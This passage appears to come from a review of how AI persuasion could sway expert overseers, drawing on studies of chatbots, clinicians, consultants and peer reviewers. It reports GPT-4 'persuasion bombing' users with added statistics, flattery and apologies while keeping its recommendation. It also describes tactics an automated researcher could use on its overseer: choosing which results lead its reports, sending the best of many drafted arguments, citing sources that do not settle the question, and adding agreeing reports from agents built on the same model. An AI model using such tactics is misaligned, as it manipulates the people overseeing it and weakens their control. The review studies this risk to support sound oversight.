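Timing may also matter, because Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect right after the conversation, while some people in the covert group had last heard the argument weeks before the survey. Among people in the covert group who had an opening for the argument within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. They were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence that the effect faded. The researchers cancelled their planned follow-up survey, so we don't know how much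 of the overt effect lasted.

A smaller experiment on the same service suggests that covert persuasion works better when someone is already discussing the topic. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to give either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and the difference was 0.101 three weeks later.

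The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to keep using it. But participants easily recognised that the overt chatbot was trying to persuade them, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher on persuasive intent than people rated a chatbot discussing autumn. The overt chatbot still shifted attitudes much more than the covert remarks did. Knowing that an automated researcher is trying to change a decision may therefore not protect an overseer very much.

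### Do laboratory studies overstate AI's influence?

Results like these support the view that AI is less influential in everyday life than in experiments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. People in experiments sign up for long conversations full of information, whereas a political canvasser has to stop a stranger from closing the door.

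Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three per thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats. The advertising evidence is weaker, since many things affect elections and an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections.

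In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible influence than to the experiments. Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But this estimate covers much more than arguing a case, including building relationships and attracting attention. An AI could be poor at those and still be very good at defending a research proposal.

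For elections, the argument from limited exposure is convincing. The Reddit experiment doesn't contradict it, because the posters had asked people to argue with them. Tadepalli suggests that the gap between experiments and real life may also show whether AI progress will extend to other hard-to-evaluate tasks, such as AI research. But if the main obstacle is getting people to listen, AI's weak influence on voters is weak evidence of how well it can argue with someone who is already listening.

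### An overseer has to read the case

Overseers are responsible for considering objections to their decisions, whereas voters can delete a text message without reading it. When an automated researcher asks to resume the stopped experiments, its overseer will normally read the request, which is entirely about the disputed decision. So neither of the main things that weakened the covert chatbot applies. The situation is much closer to the overt conversation, but Velez and colleagues chose the policy discussed there partly because few people hold firm views on it. An overseer who has studied the results may be harder to persuade.

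An overseer could restore the protection by refusing to hear appeals. That would prevent harmful reversals but also useful ones, so it would do more harm than good if many of the disputed decisions were wrong.

Even then, the AI could influence the overseer in other ways. The online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* includes the argument that decision makers may be unable to avoid AI influence, because AI could shape what their allies think and what information they see. On a smaller scale, an automated researcher that writes the weekly progress reports decides which results to put first. This gives it an opening to influence the overseer in almost every report, whereas the covert chatbot found one in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

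A busy overseer may give the arguments less attention than a paid survey participant would, but has more at stake than someone answering questions about basic income, and so has more reason to check the claims. Higher stakes alone may not be enough to prevent bad decisions, though, since a chatbot led many people to choose the worse investment fund when their own money depended on the choice.

The freedom to consult others may help more. A Reddit poster hears mostly from people trying to change the poster's mind, but an overseer can ask a colleague who agreed with stopping the experiments to look for flaws in the AI's case. The colleague would need to examine the data directly, because two people relying on the AI's summary can easily make the same mistake.

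## Doctors, consultants and other professionals given AI advice

Unlike almost all participants in the experiments described so far, doctors in studies of AI advice usually answer questions from their own profession. In a typical study, a physician reads a case, sees the diagnosis an AI suggests, and gives a final answer. The researchers know the right diagnosis, so they can count how often the advice corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.

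The AI in these studies usually gives advice without defending it. Software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan doesn't respond if the radiologist ignores the mark, whereas an automated researcher can answer each objection. Doctors' responses to advice may therefore understate how often experts would be persuaded by an AI that argues its case. But doctors may also assume that a hospital wouldn't give them software that is often wrong, while an overseer who has just stopped an experiment already doubts the AI's conclusions, so overseers could be harder to persuade than doctors.

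It also matters when physicians see the advice. In some studies, they see it before forming their own view. In others, they commit to an answer first and may then change it, which is closer to reversing a view.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it conflicts with one's own knowledge or the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The review suggests that language models could make the bias worse, because fluent and confident wording can make an answer seem more certain than it is. None of the studies it covers tested this directly.

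### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

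Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set with errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points, twice the average. Even that may understate the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

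The physicians' training in critical evaluation didn't make them immune to flawed advice. But every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the comparison can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of right advice. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a patient alone but been corrected by error-free advice, that misdiagnosis counts towards the 14 points even if the flawed advice changed nothing.

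*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes a baseline of clinicians working without AI. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right diagnosis 63% of the time without it and 53% with it. Accuracy fell from 64% to 58% among physicians and from 68% to 45% among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. These subgroup estimates are too imprecise to establish that physicians resisted the wrong advice better. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points among clinicians who had used AI before and by 10 among those who hadn't, so familiarity with AI seems to have offered little protection.

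The same study tested an AI that withheld its prediction when it was likely to be wrong. Clinicians' accuracy in the difficult cases was then 62%, almost as high as when they worked alone, although they missed more patients who had the condition. An automated researcher could also hold back objections it is unsure of. This would help an overseer only if the AI's confidence were a good indicator of whether it is right.

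### Answering first and revising afterwards

In a more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Twenty of them had practised for at least ten years since finishing their specialist training. Every physician chose an answer before seeing the one given by CORA, a language model system that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. The physicians then judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and afterwards kept or changed their own.

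Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 did worse.

The changes of mind behind this average are closer to what an overseer does. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right and the other was wrong. The physician was wrong in 171 of these and switched to the right answer in 110, or 64%. The physician was right in the other 48 and gave up the right answer in 17, or 35%. These two rates are *w* and *r*, respectively, in the earlier inequality, and the ratio of *w* to *r* is 1.8.

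CORA's advice helped because it was usually right when it disagreed with the physicians. Only 22% of the physicians' disputed answers were correct, so the advice would help as long as they gave up wrong answers at more than 0.28 times the rate at which they gave up correct ones. If they had yielded at the same rates in disputes where 80% of their decisions were correct, they would have corrected about 13 decisions in every 100 and made 28 correct ones wrong, leaving 65 correct instead of 80. At these rates, advice stops helping once more than about 64% of the disputed decisions are correct.

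The ratio of 1.8 is also close to the 1.9 estimated for members of the public whom Claude tried to persuade in the quiz. The comparison is loose, because the quiz figure comes from differences between groups, the dermatology figure comes from individual changes of mind, and CORA gave no arguments beyond its citations. Still, these specialists were answering questions in their own field, and they don't seem to have been much better than the quiz takers at telling when to yield to the AI.

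The exact figures are uncertain. Physicians were right and CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for *r* runs from about 22% to 49%. Some physicians might have changed their answers after a second look even without CORA. Chanda and colleagues also asked them not to consult colleagues or other references, either of which might have exposed a wrong answer.

Another trial shows that treating every match with an AI's wrong prediction as compliance can overcount the errors the AI caused. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist's assisted diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these (78%). Only 12 of the 93 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong with AI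 assistance, while the other 81 were also wrong without it.

However, the pathologists had few right diagnoses to lose in those cases. Without the AI, they could have been right in at most 39 of the 120, counting the 12 that changed and the 27 in which they didn't match the AI. They therefore lost at least 31% of the right diagnoses that were at risk, about the same share as the dermatologists. Some of the 12 may have changed for other reasons, since the same person doesn't always read a slide the same way twice. The many shared mistakes also support the earlier suspicion that an AI tends to be wrong about cases that people find hard too.

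### Citations and explanations

An automated researcher arguing that an overseer should reverse a decision would normally cite evidence. In the dermatology study, physicians' opinions of the citations were closely related to whether they changed their minds.

| Physician's response to CORA | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
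| Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.2 | 4.3 |

The physicians knew the subject and had read the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They almost never gave up a right answer when no citation seemed to support the advice, but they also rejected most of the good advice. When a citation did seem to support the advice, they followed right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate.

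Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. An overseer could likewise mistake a relevant source for one that settles the question. Suppose the automated researcher cites a respected paper showing that a certain statistical test detects leaked test questions. The paper may be real and relevant but contain no evidence on whether the statistical test detects paraphrased questions, which is the point in dispute.

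The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to yield. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who had already begun to doubt their own answer may have rated them more favorably. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it, or only share its topic. The result would help show whether overseers should ask an AI for sources.

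Explanations seem to have a similar drawback. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the problem. It also describes research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained fairly important errors.

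In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after reading its step-by-step reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Reading the reasoning didn't help. The physicians tended to rate biased answers poorly, so they may have noticed that something was wrong without working out the right diagnosis. An overseer could easily be in the same position after reading a long technical memo, though the study's estimates are extremely imprecise.

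Explanations are more useful when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians only correct advice on chest X-rays. Marking the relevant area of the image raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. The marks may have added little to what radiologists could see for themselves.

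### Whether experience reduces the harm

Several studies compare radiologists with different levels of experience. They include people who have done the task for a decade or more, unlike surveys that ask the public how closely they follow an issue.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

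*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which was wrong for two of the patients. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI.

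The table shows how often each group was right. The chest X-ray figures are approximations calculated from how many physicians got both, one or neither of the misleading cases right. The last column shows the drop in accuracy as a share of accuracy with correct advice.

| Task and group | With right advice | With wrong advice | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
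| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | 75% | 38% | 50% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 90% | 50% | 44% |

In mammography, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but mostly among very experienced radiologists, and even they got most of those cases wrong. With chest X-rays, radiologists were more accurate than other physicians whether the advice was right or wrong. But bad advice lowered accuracy by about as much in both groups (40 points for radiologists and 38 for the others), so the radiologists' greater skill didn't make them much less dependent on the advice.

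Neither comparison shows how the same people would have done without advice. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, compared the same radiologists with and without AI. They missed 2.7% of abnormalities on their own and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. So wrong advice probably accounts for much of the drop in the other studies too.

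Radiologists differed greatly in how well they resisted wrong advice. In the chest X-ray study, 28% rejected the wrong advice in both cases where it was given, and another 28% got both cases wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected it both times and 42% got both cases wrong. None of the traits that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled. A laboratory therefore couldn't assume that its most senior overseer would be the hardest to mislead.

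The radiologists did notice that the wrong advice was poor, rating it one point lower than the right advice on a seven-point scale, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice they believed came from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on their accuracy. Being sceptical of AI in general doesn't seem to stop people from following particular AI advice. Professionals may also deny having been influenced, which studies of self-knowledge can test. The scepticism may not last. In the 2023 study of correct advice, radiologists rated AI and human advice about equally, and were more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI.

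One study suggests that long experience can remove the bias entirely. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a difference that could be due to chance, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

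With only three radiologists at each level, the result could reflect the particular people who took part. The task may also explain it. The AI pointed to an exact spot, and an experienced neuroradiologist could look there and recognise a loop in a blood vessel. The mammogram readers had to place a whole image on a scale, where a neighbouring category can seem nearly as reasonable. If this is why the results differ, expertise should protect an overseer more when an automated researcher makes a specific claim that they can check directly, such as that a graph has the wrong baseline, than when it argues that a line of research is promising enough to continue.

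The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI. The very experienced readers improved only from 94% to 97%. If the inexperienced readers had ignored the software to avoid being misled, they would have missed many aneurysms.

People can feel pressure to follow an AI's advice even when they don't believe it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to order further tests on something the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal consequences. Another said referring doctors expect an explanation when a radiologist disagrees with the software. An automated researcher's written objection could create similar pressure. If the overseer keeps the experiments stopped and turns out to be wrong, colleagues can see that the AI had warned against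 it, whereas an overseer who restarts them can point to the AI's advice if they fail.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Reading a scan is a narrower task than deciding which research to fund. Management consultants' work is more like an overseer's, since they weigh incomplete evidence and recommend where an organisation should spend its money.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and better than those who didn't. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, but the share was 19 points lower among those with AI. A short introduction to using GPT-4 didn't protect them either. Of the consultants who received one, 60% solved the problem,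 compared with 70% of those who were only given access to GPT-4.

The experiment shows that skilled professionals can end up with worse answers when they use an AI for tasks outside its competence, but not that they gave up good answers of their own. Many may have asked GPT-4 before thinking the problem through and accepted what it wrote.

A later study by Randazzo and colleagues, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, looked at what happened when consultants did question the model. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, consultants at the same firm used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they asked for justification or pointed out inconsistencies, GPT-4 often defended its first answer, more intensely the harder they pushed, a pattern the researchers call persuasion bombing. It began by adding statistics and analysis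 that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised their questions and promised greater effort, without changing the recommendation. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of claims about its own credibility, logical arguments and friendly language.

Accounts differ on the size of the study. Walsh reports 72 consultants, described as people who tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Both could be right if 244 people did the task and 72 of them challenged the model. Walsh's count of 4,339 prompts supports this explanation, since it averages about 18 per person for 244 people but 60 for 72, which is a lot for one business problem.

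The more important uncertainty is whether the rhetoric worked. The findings Walsh reports describe what GPT-4 wrote, but include no count of consultants who changed a recommendation because of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the volume of material could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement. Randazzo goes further in an interview with Walsh, saying that people end up persuaded or worn down. That may be true, but a record of GPT-4's persuasive tactics isn't evidence of it. The lower success rate in the 2023 experiment doesn't show whether the rhetoric worked either, because it includes consultants who never challenged GPT-4.

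Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, also objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that it isn't clear the business problem had a correct answer. He adds that a person would also defend their approach when questioned. On that view, what the researchers call persuasion bombing may be ordinary argument. The model's age matters less than it may seem, though, because the first stage of GPT-4's response closely resembles what made newer models persuasive in the policy experiments, where persuaders who made more claims moved opinions further.

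A common way to check an AI's claim is to ask the AI whether it is sure or to ask it to justify the claim. The study suggests that an overseer who does this may get more argument and no new evidence. The overseer would learn more by asking for a new experiment. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the first one's output.

### When resisting is the costlier mistake

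Most of these studies were designed to detect too much trust in AI, but professionals can also lose accuracy by trusting it too little. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Professionals who made forecasts as part of their job relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

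Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A forecaster who first puts the chance of an event at 30%, sees an algorithm's forecast of 70% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The best weight depends on who tends to be more accurate. If the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of *s* and the algorithm's errors have one of *t*, and the two are independent and average zero, the weight that minimises the typical error is

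*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²).

If the forecaster and the algorithm are equally accurate, the best weight to give the algorithm's forecast is 0.5. If the forecaster's typical error is 20 points and the algorithm's is 10, the best weight is 0.8, and the combined forecast has a typical error of about 9 points. A weight of 0.25 gives a typical error of about 15 points, which is better than ignoring the algorithm but much worse than copying it. Combining the forecasts helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes, as an overseer and an automated researcher with similar training might.

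Doctors appear to give up accuracy in this way when they work with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which some physicians could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the trial's 50 participants. The median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so physicians would have gained much more from copying its answers than they did from having access to it.

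Distrust may not fully explain the gap, since some physicians may not have known how to question the model effectively. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a source of first opinions and of second opinions. Physicians were more accurate in both arrangements than with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI still weren't clearly more accurate than the AI alone.

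In the dermatology study, the published counts put CORA's accuracy at about 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians rejected right advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and followed wrong advice 17 times when their own answer was right. Rejecting right advice therefore led to about 3.6 times as many wrong answers as following wrong advice. Following wrong advice would still have done more harm overall if each wrong answer accepted from the AI did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as one the physician kept.

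People can also resist persuasion because they know too little. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) measured changes in the opinions of 30 students who read accurate texts. Half of the students studied chemical or environmental engineering. Opinions changed less on chemistry topics than on others, partly because students without the relevant knowledge stuck to their first view, as McGuire's model predicts for readers who can't take in a technical message. The result therefore can't be explained entirely by knowledge protecting people from persuasion. The study is far too small to tell us much about specialists, and since every text was accurate, it didn't test whether the chemistry students would have been better at rejecting a false one.

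An overseer could make the same mistake outside their own speciality by refusing to resume the experiments because they can't follow a sound statistical argument for doing so. In medicine, researchers can use cases with known diagnoses to find out whether resisting AI advice or yielding to it does more harm. A research laboratory would have to record its disputes and later check who had been right, including when the overseer refused and nobody ran the experiment.

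## Researchers judging research arguments and AI-written results

Researchers seldom learn whether a proposal they rejected would have worked, because nobody runs the experiment. Two linked studies of AI-written research ideas are an exception. They are closer to an overseer's situation than the medical studies, because researchers judged proposals in their own field.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

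In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers who work on language models to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting such models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and experts in a small test couldn't tell which ones the AI had written. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring the proposals on a scale of 1 to 10.

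The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 versus 4.84). The overall scores were closer, at 4.85 and 4.68, and the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. The other group agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers agreed 71.9% of the time about finished papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

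In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the first study, 19 of them written by humans and 24 by the AI. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them. The projects took 103 hours on average and ended in short papers. 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the results.

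| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' overall scores fell by about 2.0 points and the human ideas' by about 0.6. The AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures and ended up below the human ideas on each, though with only 43 ideas, the final differences could be due to chance. Someone choosing between the two groups by reading the proposals would have picked the AI ideas but would not have gotten better results.

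Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea. Six AI ideas called for human raters, but the researchers used automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the result.

Part of the fall may be due to luck in the first ratings, though. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out initially averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the full sets of AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. If that half point was luck, it would probably have disappeared in any second round of reviews, but that still leaves a fall of about 1.4 points.

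The written reviews suggest another reason. People who read only the proposals often assumed the method would work, and some wrote that the idea would be worth publishing if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, reviewers noticed that a method barely beat a simple alternative, needed too much computing power, or hadn't been tested against stronger competitors. Reviewers had almost entirely overlooked such weaknesses in the proposals.

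The way the AI ideas were selected may also have made them look better than they were. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and a model picked the most promising. Si and colleagues chose this model because it could often tell which of two papers ICLR had accepted. In one version, a researcher picked the ideas instead. Most of the human writers came up with a single idea on the spot. The best-looking of 200 proposals is probably better than average, but it probably looks better than it is. An automated researcher could likewise draft 200 arguments for resuming the stopped experiments and send the one that looks best.

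Nobody defended the ideas in either study. If a reviewer had asked why a proposal left out a strong competitor, the answer might have exposed the weakness or been a convincing excuse. The reviewers also had no earlier decision to reverse. All the ideas were about prompting. The AI was a 2024 model, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better.

The results also give overseers reason to doubt their first decisions. In most comparisons, an idea's scores before the experiments were only weakly correlated with its scores afterwards. If an overseer stopped a line of research after reading only a proposal, the decision may have been little better than a guess. That lowers *p*, the share of disputed decisions that were sound, and makes the AI's objections worth more consideration.

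### AI feedback on peer reviews

Peer review gives researchers many chances to change a written judgement. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomized trial with reviewers at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer posted a review, a system of five language models sent them private comments. These included requests to make vague criticisms more specific, pointers to passages that might already answer a reviewer's question, and notes flagging unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments.

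Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. The revisions seem to have improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. However, the writers of these 100 reviews had all adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so other revisions may have helped less.

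The feedback affected scores and acceptance decisions much less. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and the average change in scores was about the same. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

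So reviewers accepted help expressing a judgement far more often than they changed the judgement. But the AI never asked them to change it, whereas a request to resume the stopped experiments challenges the verdict. The system also withheld feedback that failed automatic quality tests, and raised a misunderstanding only if it could quote the passage that cleared it up. The trial therefore can't show how often reviewers would have followed bad advice.

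A later experiment also found that access to AI barely changed reviewers' verdicts. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those under the other policy said they had used one. Yet average paper scores differed by only 0.01 points between the policies, and acceptance rates by half a percentage point. The models were mostly used to assist reviewers rather than to argue for a verdict, so the result fits the political experiments, in which models told only to discuss a topic had no detectable effect on opinions.

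### How reviewers respond when authors argue back

Unlike the feedback system, authors argue for a different verdict. At ICLR, reviewers post their scores, authors reply in a rebuttal, and reviewers can then change the scores. The reviewers are in much the same position as an overseer hearing a case for reversal, except that those persuading them are usually human.

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared 73,231 review scores from 2024 and 2025 before and after rebuttals. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged and raised 17% in 2024, and left 75% unchanged and raised 23% in 2025. They lowered about 1% in each year. The scores that rose in 2025 went from 4.64 to 6.34 on average. After these changes, nearly 20% of the papers that had ranked in the top 30% fell out of it in each year.

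Authors often complain that reviewers cling to their first scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) with 108 people who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in computer science or a related field. Each reviewed a made-up paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops. The control group saw an animated chart in which the tool produced a large improvement. The other group saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical error, showed them the working animation and invited them to revise their scores.

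The average overall score in this group rose from 5.52 to 5.91, close to the control group's 6.04. The score for the paper's evidence rose from 1.91 to 2.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.35 in the control group. Neither remaining difference between the groups was significant, so there was no sign that the first scores had limited how far reviewers revised their ratings.

Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen chart changed their overall score, yet the group's scores ended up roughly where they should have been, so a low rate of reversals is not in itself a sign of stubbornness. But this was an easy case, because the new evidence was a clear chart and the reviewers could blame a technical fault rather than admit a mistake. An overseer who has misread a graph and defended the resulting decision to colleagues may find it harder to change their mind.

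Reviewers seem to respond to one another as well as to authors. Kargaran and colleagues found that the best predictors of a change in a reviewer's score were that reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who had scored a paper lower than the others were more likely to raise their scores. Replies that backed a clarification with evidence were associated with raised scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones, but these links were weaker. Many increases came within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for most authors to have replied. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, found a similar pattern at a 2018 language-processing conference, where authors' responses had only a marginal effect.

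Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. They also describe a randomized trial at ICML that found no evidence of herding when reviewers discussed papers. Moving towards one's colleagues can be reasonable, because a reviewer who disagrees with three others is more likely to be the one who is wrong. An automated researcher could create similar pressure to agree by attaching supportive reports from five other agents, but their agreement would add little evidence if all five run on the same model.

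Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence that the group has found the right answer. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper in 2025 rose from 0.15 before rebuttals and discussion to 0.33 afterwards. The paper also cites an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, where two committees separately reviewed the same papers and the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If discussion had mostly corrected mistakes, the two committees should have agreed noticeably more afterwards.

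The same paper describes a simulation that drew each review's final ICLR score from real reviews that had started with the same score and about as far from the other reviewers' average. The simulation used no information about the authors' arguments, yet it replaced 19% and 21% of the papers at the top of the list in the two years, compared with 23% and 26% in reality. The arguments may still have determined which particular papers rose, but a large reshuffling of the list is not evidence that reviewers were responding to good arguments.

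Reviewers may also adjust a score to get the outcome they want. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that 65.6% of half-point changes were at boundaries where they could alter the recommendation, but this may be because scores are common near those boundaries.

### Rebuttals written by AI

By 2026, several groups had built systems to help authors write rebuttals. In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) trained a model to infer a reviewer's attitude, main concern and expertise from the review, plan a strategy, and write a reply. This tailoring is more relevant to research overseers than the demographic profiles in the political experiments, because the model works from the reviewer's own objections. An automated researcher could do the same with an overseer's written reasons for stopping an experiment.

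He and colleagues report that the trained model's replies scored an average of 18.3% higher than the original model's on automated measures and also did well with human judges. But a reply can earn a high rating without changing a reviewer's mind. The researchers also left comments that called for a new experiment out of the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to invent results, though those may be the comments that matter most in a real dispute.

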